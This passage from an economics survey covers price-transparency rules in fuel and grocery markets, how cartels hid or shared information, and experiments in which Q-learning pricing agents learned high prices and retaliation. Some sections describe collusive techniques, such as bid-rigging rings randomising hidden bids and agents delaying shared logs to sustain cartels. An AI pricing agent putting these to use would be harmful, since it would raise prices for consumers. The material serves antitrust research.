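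A driver who used the website to always go to the cheapest station within one to five kilometres, instead of picking one at random, would have saved only 8 to 38 dollars a year. Luco estimates that the average station earned about 27,000 dollars more in 2013.

### Israeli supermarkets and Italian motorways

Israel required large supermarket chains to post their prices online in 2015. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) estimates that prices fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to the prices of goods the rule did not affect. According to Luco, price differences between shops shrank quickly, while the price level fell only several months later.

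Few shoppers compare thousands of products themselves, and Montag and colleagues argue that the published prices reached them through advertising. Cheap chains had always claimed to be cheap, and price comparisons based on the published data made the claim credible. More shoppers could then make an informed choice of chain without looking up any prices.

Luco also cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta of signs on Italian motorways that showed drivers the prices of nearby stations. Margins fell by 20 percent on average. Italian drivers saw the signs just as they were choosing where to stop, whereas Chilean drivers had to visit a website or open an app.

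### Twelve years of learning in Perth

Since 2001 the FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations in Perth, Australia, to report the next day's prices each afternoon to the authorities, who publish them. Each station has to keep its price for 24 hours from the next morning. Rivals therefore get a complete and accurate list every day, and no station can lower its price during the day to undercut another.

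Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied fifteen years of prices from every station in the city and found that the stations came to coordinate gradually, over about three years in the middle of that period. BP, the largest chain, led by raising its prices and experimenting with their timing until its rivals followed. The market settled into a pattern of large increases on Thursdays, followed by cuts of about two cents a day. Competition softened and margins rose. According to Luco, the stations took twelve years to learn this.

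Stations in Perth could see each other's prices for years before they coordinated on higher ones, which the folk theorems allow. Price leadership helped because a visible increase on the same day every week gave the other stations a simple rule to follow, so they did not need to meet.

Byrne and de Roos set out to explain how the stations moved from one pattern to another under the same rule, so they did not compare Perth with a city that lacked FuelWatch. Their findings therefore don't establish whether prices would have been lower without the scheme. They do show that a study covering only a scheme's first years can miss its effect on collusion.

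### The dispute over Germany's fuel database

Petrol stations in Germany have had to report price changes "in real time" since 31 August 2013, according to *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* by the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority. A database of these prices began trial operation that September and regular operation in December. It passes the prices to independent websites and apps, which show them to drivers. In 2011, the authority had found that five oil companies dominated the market and that prices were higher than they would be under working competition.

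Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017), in *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices*, concluded that Germany's fuel price database raised both petrol and diesel prices. They compared Germany with 26 other European countries before and after the database was introduced. They warned that although drivers can compare prices with an app, stations can do the same at almost no cost.

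Horvath (2019), in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, found the opposite. He first compared each of 6,384 German stations with itself from May 2013 to March 2014, allowing for changes in the oil price. Margins fell by about 2 cents per litre from an average of 8.7. For the months before the database existed, he used prices that drivers had reported to a website. The two sources agreed almost perfectly in the weeks when both were available. In this comparison, any other change in the German market that winter would also appear as an effect of the database.

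Horvath also compared Germany with 18 other eurozone countries, using weekly national averages from 2012 to 2014. German margins fell by about 1 cent more than margins in the other countries. A driver who uses six litres a day saves between 1.80 and 3.60 euros a month.

The comparison of countries also has a weakness, because some of the other countries were regulating fuel prices too. France and Spain had required stations to report prices since 2007, while Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg limited price changes. Countries also differ in how quickly pump prices respond to changes in the price of crude oil.

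Montag and colleagues compared individual stations in Germany and France instead of national averages. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the French stations whose earlier price movements most resembled those in Germany, and then measures how far German prices moved away from this weighted group. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent. The effect was largest in the first five months and then settled at between 1 and 2 percent. These are small shares of the pump price, which consists mostly of taxes and crude oil, but the evening margin on petrol fell by around 3 cents when gross margins averaged about 11 cents.

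They also found a fall when they compared only stations between 20 and 100 kilometres from the border, and again when they used the 26 other EU countries as controls. The last comparison is close to the one Dewenter and colleagues made, so the choice of countries alone does not explain the disagreement.

| Study | What Germany is compared with | Period | German prices or margins |
|---|---|---|---|
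| Dewenter and colleagues | Other European countries | Long | Rose |
| Horvath | The same stations earlier; 18 eurozone countries | 2013–14; 2012–14 | Fell |
| Montag and colleagues | French stations, weighted; 26 EU countries | Mainly 2013–14 | Fell |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | Controls weighted by the synthetic method | 2005–18 | Fell |

Horvath suggests that Dewenter and colleagues found an increase because they covered a much longer period, when other market changes could have affected prices. But Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, covered fourteen years and found that the database lowered German prices by 2 to 3 cents per litre, particularly in the long run. They used the same synthetic method as Montag and colleagues. The only study to find an increase combined a long period with a plain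 comparison of countries. Over many years, national prices drift apart for reasons unrelated to the database, and a plain comparison would count that drift as an effect. A short period or a weighted control group reduces this error. This explanation is an inference from the study designs, but it accounts for all four results.

Dewenter worked on both the study that found a price increase and the later one that found a fall. Heimeshoff, another author of the first study, wrote with Haucap and Kehder that the fear of collusion appeared unwarranted and that competition had intensified. On balance, the evidence indicates that prices fell, by a few cents at most.

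### Petrol and diesel at the same pump

Differences within Germany are harder to attribute to a national trend. The same stations sell petrol and diesel, so any improvement in their ability to watch each other should affect both fuels. But diesel drivers had more to gain from finding a cheap station, because in 2013 and 2014 diesel cars covered 20,500 kilometres a year on average, compared with 11,000 for petrol cars. Before the database existed, one app received about 64 percent more price reports from drivers per diesel car than per petrol car.

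Diesel drivers were therefore better informed from the start, so a database equally likely to reach any driver newly informs fewer of them. Suppose the database reaches one buyer in five in the model of identical goods. If 15 percent of buyers already compared prices, the average price falls from 85 to 68 percent of the monopoly price. If 30 percent did, it falls less, from 70 to 56 percent. Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, which is consistent with this prediction.

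Some radio stations in Bavaria began announcing the lowest local petrol prices months after the database opened. Montag and colleagues compared fuel prices inside a broadcaster's reception area with prices elsewhere in Bavaria, and found that the broadcasts could lower local prices further. Rival petrol stations could already see these prices in the database, so the broadcasts mostly changed what buyers knew.

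Changes in the pattern of prices are consistent with this. German stations used to raise prices quickly when their costs rose and lower them slowly when costs fell. Frondel, Vance and colleagues (2019), in *Increased Market Transparency in Germany's Gasoline Market*, studied daily prices at over 5,000 stations and found that this pattern reversed after the database opened. Stations then passed on cost reductions more strongly than cost increases. Researchers later used the same database to study stations that adopted pricing software.

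### Showing buyers only part of the list

Austria's price website shows drivers only the cheaper half of nearby stations, because the regulator feared that a full list would help sellers collude. *Market Transparency and Consumer Search* (Martin, 2020) uses a model fitted to German prices to estimate what would happen if Germany did the same. Giving drivers fewer stations to compare would raise average prices by 1.1 percent, but competition among stations for a place on the list would lower them by 1.6 percent, for a net fall of 0.5 percent. Showing only the cheapest fifth would be best for consumers, reducing what drivers pay by 1.2 percent.

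Drivers who don't use the website would get all the benefit. Those who do would lose slightly, because the list would more often send them to distant stations or ones with fewer services. Martin also assumes that stations compete afresh each day, so his estimates leave out collusion, which was the Austrian regulator's reason for the rule. A list of the cheapest stations would do little to hide price cuts from rivals, since a station that undercuts the others is the most likely to appear on it.

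Making prices more predictable can also hurt buyers. Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may lower them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a 2026 study, finds that the rule reduced daily price cycles from eight to one and made prices easier to compare. Margins on petrol nevertheless rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, while margins on diesel did not change significantly. This may be because a station that sets its noon price too low cannot raise it until the next day, so each station has a reason to start high and lower its price later.

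The figures cover only the fourteen days around the change, which is too short a period to show whether the increase will last. Austria has limited price increases in a similar way since 2011, and Bernhardt and colleagues found that its rule at first lowered petrol prices. Later transparency measures more than offset that fall.

### Where prices rose and where they fell

| Market | What the rule or sign made visible | Main comparison | Effect |
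|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Each firm's invoice prices | Before and after | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Pump prices on a website | Regions that joined later | Margins up 9% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Shelf prices online | Goods the rule did not affect | Prices down 4–5% |
| Italian motorways | Rivals' prices on road signs | Before and after the signs | Margins down 20% |
| German fuel | Pump prices through apps | French stations | Prices down about 2–3% |
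| Perth petrol | The next day's prices | Same city over fifteen years | Margins up after about a decade |

Denmark and Germany differ most clearly in what sellers knew before prices were published. Danish concrete firms could not see each other's discounts until the authority published them. In Germany, the large oil companies already required their stations to check local competitors' prices several times a day, so rivals learned little from the German database, and most of the new information went to drivers.

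Buyers also have to use the information. By December 2014, three German price apps together had more than 70 million page views a month. Montag attributes part of this use to easy access to the data, which let 44 websites and apps offer it within a year, whereas app developers in Chile and Australia faced higher barriers. In Chile, buyers rarely searched for prices near the average station, and margins fell only where searching was common.

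The number of sellers matters too, though less clearly. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) find in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* that disclosure lowers prices more where there are many sellers, where buyers knew little beforehand, and where information campaigns follow. German stations with no rival within five kilometres reduced their prices least. Luco found that prices rose less in Chilean areas with more stations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

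In the model in Stühmeier's *Price Disclosure Rules and Consumer Price Comparison*, compulsory price reporting helps buyers if they keep comparing prices as much as before. But sellers adjust their prices in ways that lead buyers to compare less, and prices can end up higher than without the rule. Evidence is mixed on how far buyers' use of published prices offsets the effect of sellers seeing them. Luco cites two studies of South Korea's petrol market, one of which found slightly higher margins where more people had smartphones, while the other found lower margins.

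Comparisons between countries can't isolate a single cause because the markets differ in too many ways. For example, concrete buyers are builders placing large orders, while supermarket shoppers fill a basket. Comparisons within one country are stronger evidence, and in both Chile and Germany they link lower prices to buyers who learned something new from the published prices and used it. They provide less evidence about the effect of transparency among sellers, because the same rule made every station in each country visible to its rivals. That effect can also go either way. In Australia, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, oil companies' profits rose by an estimated 33 million Australian dollars a year after the retailer Coles lost its quick view of rivals' prices.

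## When visibility makes collusion harder

Petrol retailers in Australia earned more after Coles lost quick access to their prices, and other sellers have also done better with less information about each other. Several European cartels took trouble to keep each member's sales secret from the other members. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2018 paper on cartels explains this secrecy by the deviation effect, in which a record that helps a cartel catch a cheat can also help the cheat decide where and when to undercut. Legal caution does not explain it, because these cartels were illegal whatever figures they shared.

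### Firms that stay out of each other's markets

The model has as many markets as firms. A market can be a country, a type of product or a large customer. Each firm has a home market, which it can supply at least as cheaply as any rival, and demand and costs vary from round to round. The firms set prices in every market, and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Total profit is highest if each firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out everywhere else. The economist Joseph Harrington, who surveyed European cartel cases, calls this the home-market principle. In the cartel for choline chloride, a feed additive, European and North American producers agreed to leave each other's markets.

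A firm breaks such an agreement by entering a rival's market at a slightly lower price. Four assumptions determine how information affects that temptation:

1. A firm can always tell whether a rival has tried to sell in its home market. This is plausible when firms divide up countries or large customers, because a firm notices when its customer buys elsewhere.
2. A signal about one price carries no direct information about other prices, demand or costs.
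3. Future demand and costs at home depend only on current conditions at home, so a firm needs no news from other markets to set the best price there.
4. Every firm knows every other firm's costs, which lets the firms punish an intruder as harshly as possible by selling at cost.

The first assumption removes the monitoring effect, because the firms catch every intruder whatever else they see. The third removes the coordination effect, which leaves only the deviation effect.

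By Theorem 1 in the paper, improving each firm's information in Blackwell's sense never lowers the discount factor δ that the firms need to sustain full monopoly profits in this way. Under two further technical conditions, strictly better information strictly raises the required δ.

The proof compares an intruder's loss with its gain. The intruder loses its future profits at home, which depend only on conditions there, so news from other markets does not change the loss. Its gain depends on how well it can guess the prices and demand in the markets it enters. Better information makes its beliefs about those markets more extreme, which lets it choose a more profitable set of prices at the most tempting moments. The agreement has to hold even at those moments, so the firms need more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a version for firms that know nothing about each other's costs and never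 post a price below their own costs.

### Ten firms in ten markets

One of their examples shows the size of the effect. Ten firms each supply their home market at no cost and any other market at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers in a market take s − p units at price p, where s is either 3 or 4 and stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.8. The markets are paired so that one market in each pair has s = 3 whenever the other has s = 4. Five of the ten markets therefore have s = 4 in every round, and total industry sales do not reveal which five.

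After a low round, a home firm expects s to be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, and its monopoly price is half of that, 1.6. After a high round it expects 3.8 and charges 1.9.

A firm is most tempted to cheat when its home market has just been low, because its home profits are then lowest. It also knows that the paired market has just been high. If it enters that market at a price just below 1.9, it sells 1.9 units at a margin of 0.9 and gains 1.71. Its gain in the other eight markets depends on what it can see.

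If the firm sees only industry sales, each of those eight markets is equally likely to have a price of 1.6 or 1.9. A price just below 1.6 always wins the market and sells 1.9 units on average at a margin of 0.6, for a gain of 1.14. A price just below 1.9 wins only half the time and gains 0.855 on average, so the firm chooses the lower price in all eight markets. If it sees all prices and sales, it knows which four markets have the low price and which four have the high one. It then gains 0.96 in each low-price market and 1.71 in each high-price market, or 1.335 on average.

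The general formulas in the paper give the same totals. With L = 3.2, H = 3.8, c = 1 and n = 10, the best deviation gains

(n − 2) × max{H(L − 2c)/4, H(H − 2c)/8} + H(H − 2c)/4 = 8 × 1.14 + 1.71 = 10.83

when the firm sees only industry sales, and

(n − 2) × [L(L − 2c)/8 + H(H − 2c)/8] + H(H − 2c)/4 = 8 × 1.335 + 1.71 = 12.39

when it sees everything. In an intermediate case, firms see each other's prices but not each other's sales. A price reveals demand one round late, because the home firm chose it on the basis of the round before. The deviator then gains 1.2 per market in the eight markets.

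The firms can deter a deviation if the intruder would gain no more from it than it would lose in home profits. The lost profits are worth 3.085δ/(1 − δ) − 0.315δ/(1 − 0.6δ), where the second term accounts for weak demand at home in the next few rounds.

| What each firm sees besides its own sales | Gain from the best deviation | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sales only | 10.83 | 0.786 |
| Rivals' prices as well | 11.31 | 0.793 |
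| Rivals' prices and sales | 12.39 | 0.807 |

Firms with a δ of 0.8 could therefore hold monopoly prices if they shared only a total, but not if they showed each other their individual figures. This difference arises only in a narrow range of δ, which disappears if the persistence of demand is 0.5, because last round's demand then does not help predict this round's.

This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, which covers only groups whose members all act on the same public signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend it to markets where demand and costs change, as long as every firm can observe them. Firms that share only a total meet neither requirement, because each also knows its own sales and the demand in its own market.

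### When partial information suits a cartel best

Firms usually cannot be sure of detecting a rival that enters their market, so better information helps them cheat as well as detect cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky study this with two firms and a measure of transparency, r, between 0 and 1. Each firm receives a signal about its rival's demand that is right with probability (1 + r)/2. If a firm enters its rival's market and wins no customers, the rival finds out with probability r. If it wins customers, the rival always finds out.

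At r = 1, a firm knows when its rival is charging the high price, so it can enter exactly then and always win. At r = 0, it has to guess, but a wrong guess does it no harm because the rival never learns of it. In both cases the firm risks punishment only when it has taken the market, so collusion requires the same patience at r = 0 as at r = 1. The cartel does best at values of r in between, where a firm can guess wrong and be found out.

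The size of the improvement depends on w, the highest probability a firm can assign to its rival charging the high price. The loss needed to deter a deviation shrinks by a factor of 1 + r(1/w − 1). When the persistence of demand is 0.8, the best r is about 0.25, which reduces the loss needed by about 7 percent. When it is 0.6, the best r is about 0.36 and the reduction is about 12 percent. The cartel should share less information when demand is more persistent, because the information stays useful to a cheating firm for longer.

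Information about demand can also help a cartel set the most profitable price. Suppose two sellers supply the same product at no cost, buyers take s − p units at price p, and s is 2 or 4 with equal probability in every round. If the sellers know s, they can charge the monopoly price, which is 1 when s is 2 and 2 when s is 4, and earn a combined average of 2.5 per round. If they don't know s, the best single price is 1.5 and they earn 2.25.

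However, sellers who know that demand is high also know that undercutting is most profitable then. They need a δ of at least 0.615 to hold monopoly prices in every round, while sellers who don't know s need only 0.5. At a δ of exactly 0.5, sellers who know s can earn no more in high rounds than in low ones. They have to cut the price to about 0.27 whenever demand is high, so together they earn 1 per round, less than half of what they would earn without knowing s. Patient sellers do best with full information, and sellers with a δ between 0.5 and 0.615 do best with partial information.

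*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses a shared pricing algorithm that observes demand when the sellers do not, and that recommends prices to all of them. To maximise the sellers' joint profit, the algorithm should report the level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise report only that it is above the cutoff. The sellers then charge the same price whenever demand is above the cutoff, and when demand is only just above it, that price is higher than a monopolist would charge. This happens in the example, where the price of 1.5 exceeds the monopoly price when s is 2. At every level of demand, prices are higher and buyers are worse off than if all the sellers could see demand.

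That result assumes identical products and demand that varies independently over time. If products differ, the algorithm may do better by hiding middling demand and revealing very high or low demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in the case of RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, but they say the available evidence is limited.

Privacy can help a cartel even when demand and costs never change. Suppose firm 1 can charge a low price at home, which keeps firm 2 out, or a high price, which earns more but invites firm 2 in. Firm 1 is so impatient that it will charge the low price only if it can charge the high price in the next round. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows that the high price comes next, so it enters. A go-between can prevent this by telling firm 1 to alternate without telling firm 2 which rounds are which. Firm 2 then never thinks the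 high price is more than 50 percent likely, so it stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. They get a more realistic discount factor for one firm, 0.949, by making one market a hundred times larger, but the other firm's is still 0.142. The example shows that the effect is possible, but it is little evidence of how common the effect is.

### Cartels that shared only totals

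The Italian members of the cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used to make electrodes and semiconductors, passed around a calculator at their meetings. Each firm secretly added its own sales, and at the end everyone could see the total. Each firm could then work out its own market share, but not the others'. The firms had also listed sixteen major customers and frozen each member's share of the sales to them.

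The copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, offers better evidence because its members changed how they shared data. At first, each producer reported its deliveries by country, and one man compiled them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, the members reported to a statistical bureau that sent back only totals. They shared less detail as their sharing methods improved and their cooperation deepened. They also protected each other's home markets, and a designated leader in each country decided on price changes. Until at least 1995, national certification labels on the tubes made foreign sales easy to spot, much as the first assumption of Theorem 1 requires.

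Four plasterboard producers gave their figures in confidence to an independent consultant, who reported back the total. The two makers of methylglucamine, a pharmaceutical ingredient, agreed not to compete for each other's customers and exchanged sales figures only occasionally. One of them, Merck, believed each had half the market, when its own share was around 65 percent.

A simpler explanation is that firms report more honestly if nobody else will see their individual figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky find this plausible but note that some cartels had their members' books audited and could have obtained the full figures anyway. Their own explanation still applies in those cases, but the statistical support for it is weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided up markets, compared with ten of the other twenty in Harrington's survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge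 that the relationship is not statistically significant and that the classifications are subjective. The cases are consistent with their theory but don't rule out the simpler explanation.

### A bidding ring that hid the winning bid

Court records from Japan come closer to showing why a cartel wanted secrecy. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021) studied building contractors in Kumatori who took turns winning the town's sealed-bid auctions until the police investigated them in 2007. In most auctions the losing members bid just above the chosen winner. The gap between the two lowest bids averaged 0.94 percent of the reserve price, the most the town would pay, and never exceeded 4 percent.

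An auction in August 2006 for rebuilding a public housing complex was about 17.5 times the usual size. The chosen winner, Imakatsu Construction, took unusual precautions:

- Its owner had the project plans collected from the other four bidders straight after the town's briefing, so that they could not estimate their costs. The bidders got them back the day before the auction.
- The ring usually gave out bidding instructions two days ahead. This time an associate of the owner waited until the day itself, when he showed each bidder a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen.
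- He did not tell them what Imakatsu would bid.

Imakatsu bid 630 million yen and the other bidders bid between 705 and 723 million, a gap of 11.4 percent. According to the court, the organisers had set the losing bids that high to make the winning bid hard to guess.

The paper's model shows why a large gap can be worth the lost money. Suppose that staying in the ring is worth 100 to a designated loser and that bids are measured above cost. If the losers know the winning bid, any of them can undercut it slightly and keep almost all the profit, so the winner cannot safely bid more than 100. Suppose instead that the winner draws its bid at random, so that a rival who bids b wins with probability 100/b. A rival that bids 150 would win two times in three and earn 100 on average, no more than it gets by staying in the ring. At a δ of 0.9, the winner can draw bids from 100 up to 190. Its average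 bid is about 164, compared with 100 when the others know the bid.

The upper limit exists because the winner also has to stick to the agreement. A winner that draws 100 could raise its bid to almost 190 and still win, and the threat of losing its future turns is just enough to stop it. In a later version of the paper, Kawai and colleagues fitted the model to the ring's bids and estimated that random bidding may raise the firms' profits by about 56 percent.

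The court rulings document the secrecy and the motive for it, which is more than the European cases do. They do not establish that Imakatsu drew its bid at random, and only one auction was large enough to test the prediction. The ring also hid different information than the European cartels did. In the model, the losers don't know the winner's bid before the auction, but every bid becomes public afterward, so the members can always identify a loser who undercuts the winner. If the winner departs from the bid drawn for it, the go-between who drew it may be the only one to notice.

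### One petrol retailer loses its view

In Melbourne, the five largest petrol retailers used a platform run by Informed Sources to share the price at every station every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers could not see the data. Australia's competition authority sued in 2014, arguing that the platform helped the retailers coordinate. Under a settlement, Coles left the platform in April 2016, and the authority called this an extremely positive step for competition.

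Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that prices rose instead. Margins rose by an average of 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four retailers, compared with 3.5 cents in Perth when stations there learned to coordinate. After Coles left, the platform sent people to record the prices at up to 98 Coles stations once a day, so Coles's rivals could still see its prices, but Coles could no longer follow theirs closely.

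Byrne and colleagues explain the price increase by price commitment. A seller that cannot react quickly is in effect committed to its price, and its rivals know this. If detection had been the main influence, prices should have fallen, because Coles had become worse at noticing undercutting, and the platform had moved its price checkers to Coles and stopped verifying what the other retailers reported.

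Their model is a version of the street with a shop at each end. Suppose crossing the whole street costs a buyer 8 cents. If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges 8 cents above cost, gets half the buyers and earns 4 cents per buyer on the street. If one shop has to set its price first and the other can respond, the first shop knows that if it raises its price, the other will too. It charges 12 cents above cost and the other charges 10. The first shop gets only 37.5 percent of the buyers but earns 4.5 cents per buyer on the street, while the other earns 6.25 cents. Both gain, and the better-informed one gains more. This doesn't depend on either shop fearing punishment, so it can happen without collusion.

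The Melbourne data match these predictions closely. In the first tenth of a price cycle, the average number of price cuts at Coles stations fell from 1.7 to 0.5, while its rivals changed their prices as often as before but in smaller steps. In surveys of drivers, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 to 30 percent between 2015 and 2017. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4 percent and the profits of the other retailers by 38 to 77 percent. Coles received about 7 percent of the industry's extra profit.

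The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on profits. Byrne and colleagues had daily prices from hundreds of stations, and the change lasted for years. But Coles left the platform in every city at once, so they had no unaffected city to compare with. Coles's prices also began to diverge in March, a month before its contract ended. The market shares come from fewer than 200 respondents a year, and the profit figures also depend on a model of where drivers buy. Three of the five researchers had worked for a party to the case, two for the authority and one for the retailer 7-Eleven. The version published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion about prices and profits.

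### Copying the most profitable seller

Information about rivals can also increase competition when people use it to imitate each other. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, ran experiments in which people acted as firms and chose how much to produce. Players competed less when they knew more about demand and costs, but harder when they knew more about each other's output and profits. Some players copied the most successful player when they could identify them, while others moved towards the best response to their rivals' previous output.

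Imitation has this effect because all the firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most. Suppose four firms each have a cost of 20 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 10 and earns 400. If one raises its output to 15, it earns 525 and the others earn 350 each. If the others copy it, all four earn 300.

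Firms that respond only to their own profits would stop at 16 each, the Cournot output, where each earns 256. Firms that imitate the most profitable firm produce more. If one firm increases its output from 16 to 18, its profit falls to 252, but the others' profits fall to 224, so they copy it. Output rises until each firm produces 20, when the price equals cost and no firm earns a profit.

### Agents that can calculate a deviation

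These studies are about firms and people, so applying them to software agents is inference. An agent that reads ten rivals' logs could recalculate the most profitable set of prices every round, which would have been laborious for a cartel's managers. The deviation effect should therefore be stronger among agents that have divided up markets, if each can read the others' full logs. But it would matter only for agents whose patience is close to the threshold. Agents that change prices every minute and expect to stay in the market probably have a δ far above 0.807, and could sustain the agreement whether or not the logs were open.

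The age of a log would also matter. In the ten-market example, the deviator's gain falls from 12.39 to 11.31 if rivals can read the log only one round late, and to 10.83 if they can read it only two rounds late, the same as if they saw only the total. Old logs still help firms work out who broke an agreement. Colluding agents might therefore prefer to delay their logs, while a cartel member planning to cheat would want them available immediately.

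In sealed bidding, readable code threatens a ring when the designated winner's program always computes the same bid from the same inputs, because a rival that can read the code and the inputs can work out the bid and undercut it. If the program instead draws its bid at random and keeps the draw secret, readable code would do little to break up the ring, since the rival learns only the odds of each bid, which the losers in the model of Kawai and colleagues already know.

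Coles's position is like that of an agent that others can read but that cannot read them. Cutting off one agent's access to its rivals' logs could raise prices in the same way, if the agent has no other quick source of their prices. An agent that can look up posted prices on the web has made no commitment, so the effect should be weaker where prices are public.

Whether an agent imitates its rivals would depend on how developers build or instruct it. An agent that calculates its best response does not need to copy a rival's output, but one instructed to earn more than its competitors, or one that learns by copying the strategy with the best record, could use the same logs to drive prices down towards cost.

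## Pricing agents with more or less information

Experiments with pricing software can isolate the effect of information better than studies of cartels or petrol stations, because the experimenter decides what each agent sees. Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, and several newer ones use language models.

### How a Q-learning agent learns a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it can be in and one column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the agent updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

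new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate, α, determines how far one round moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, and the agent earns 0.30 and moves to a row whose highest estimate is 6.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

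The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate in its current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random to learn about prices it would otherwise never try. In most experiments these random picks become rarer until they stop. The agent has no built-in knowledge of how demand works or what a trigger strategy is.

The rows determine what the agent can react to. If the developer gives it a separate row for each possible value of the rival's last price, it can learn to answer a price cut with a cut of its own. With only one row, it cannot respond to the rival.

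### Visible prices and a noisy market price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies pricing agents that can see both sellers' last prices. Two sellers of slightly different goods each choose among 15 prices, so each agent has 225 rows, one for every combination of last prices. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Sellers who competed only once would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

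The pricing agents studied by Calvano and his co-authors settled well above the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that the agents earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought. When Calvano's team forced one agent to undercut for a single round, its rival also cut its price, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the following rounds. The team interpreted this as a learned system of reward and punishment, and found similar results when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

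In their next paper, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied agents that could not see their rivals' actions. They adapted Green and Porter's market, where firms see only a noisy market price. The agents still learned to collude when given enough time. A low market price set off a price war, whether a rival had overproduced or demand had been weak.

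The agents therefore fought price wars even though none of them had cheated, as Green and Porter predicted. The wars were harsh at first and faded gradually, whereas firms in Green and Porter's model return to collusion all at once after a fixed time. The difference in profits between the two experiments does not cleanly measure how much the noise lowered profits, because the agents set prices in one and quantities in the other.

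Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, let Q-learning agents see the current strength of demand as well as each other's past prices. Patient agents mostly charged the same high price whatever the demand. After a forced price cut, prices stayed low for a long time and then jumped back up. Moderately patient agents charged less when demand was strong, because undercutting is most tempting then.

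When Ye let only one of the two agents see demand, this pattern disappeared. The informed agent lowered its price when demand was strong, the other agent treated the cut as a deviation, and the resulting price wars left prices low at every level of demand. Each agent saw as much of the other's prices as before, so the unequal information about demand caused the low prices.

### What the learned retaliation deters

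A price drop followed by a recovery looks like punishment, but it deters undercutting only if it makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 2020 market, then froze their tables so the agents could no longer learn or experiment. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

The results matched the published pattern. After a forced undercut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of the pairs, and in 1,006 both agents returned to their old prices or price cycle. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

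But the agents reacted to a price increase in the same way. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and then both returned to their earlier prices. It is hard to see why sellers would punish a rival for charging more, although a trigger strategy may punish any departure from the expected price. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed the same oddity in this market.

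The frozen tables suggest a mechanical explanation for why prices recover after a disturbance. The agents' last prices determine their next prices, so each pair of tables fixes a path from every one of the 225 starting points. In 914 pairs of tables, all 225 paths ended in the same place, so those pairs will return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for the trained ones.

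Two further tests matched the agents with opponents they had not trained against. When facing a scripted grim trigger that began by cooperating, 77 percent of agents undercut it within four rounds, which set off its permanent punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, the average price fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in 2020 when they swapped partners and let the agents keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, and the agents took tens of thousands of rounds to recover part of the loss.

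The most damaging result comes from deviations other than a single undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the strategy of each agent's rival fixed and calculated the agent's most profitable plan against it, accounting for all of the rival's reactions. These plans raised profits by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one agent could gain. Prices stayed high only because the agents had stopped experimenting before they found these more profitable plans.

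Longer training might have closed the gap. Five pairs trained until their tables stopped changing, as in the 2020 experiment, still left 10.4 percent unclaimed on average. That gap is smaller, but the sample is very small. Calvano and colleagues also reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium on the path they actually played, which is compatible with there being a profitable plan that leaves the path. The test is also demanding, because an agent would have to know its rival's whole table to carry out the best plan.

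Researchers disagree about whether to call such pricing collusion. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argue that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Spurious collusion means high prices that last only because an agent has not learned that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso place the learned prices between the two, because the threat of punishment is real for a one-round undercut but not for the best deviation.

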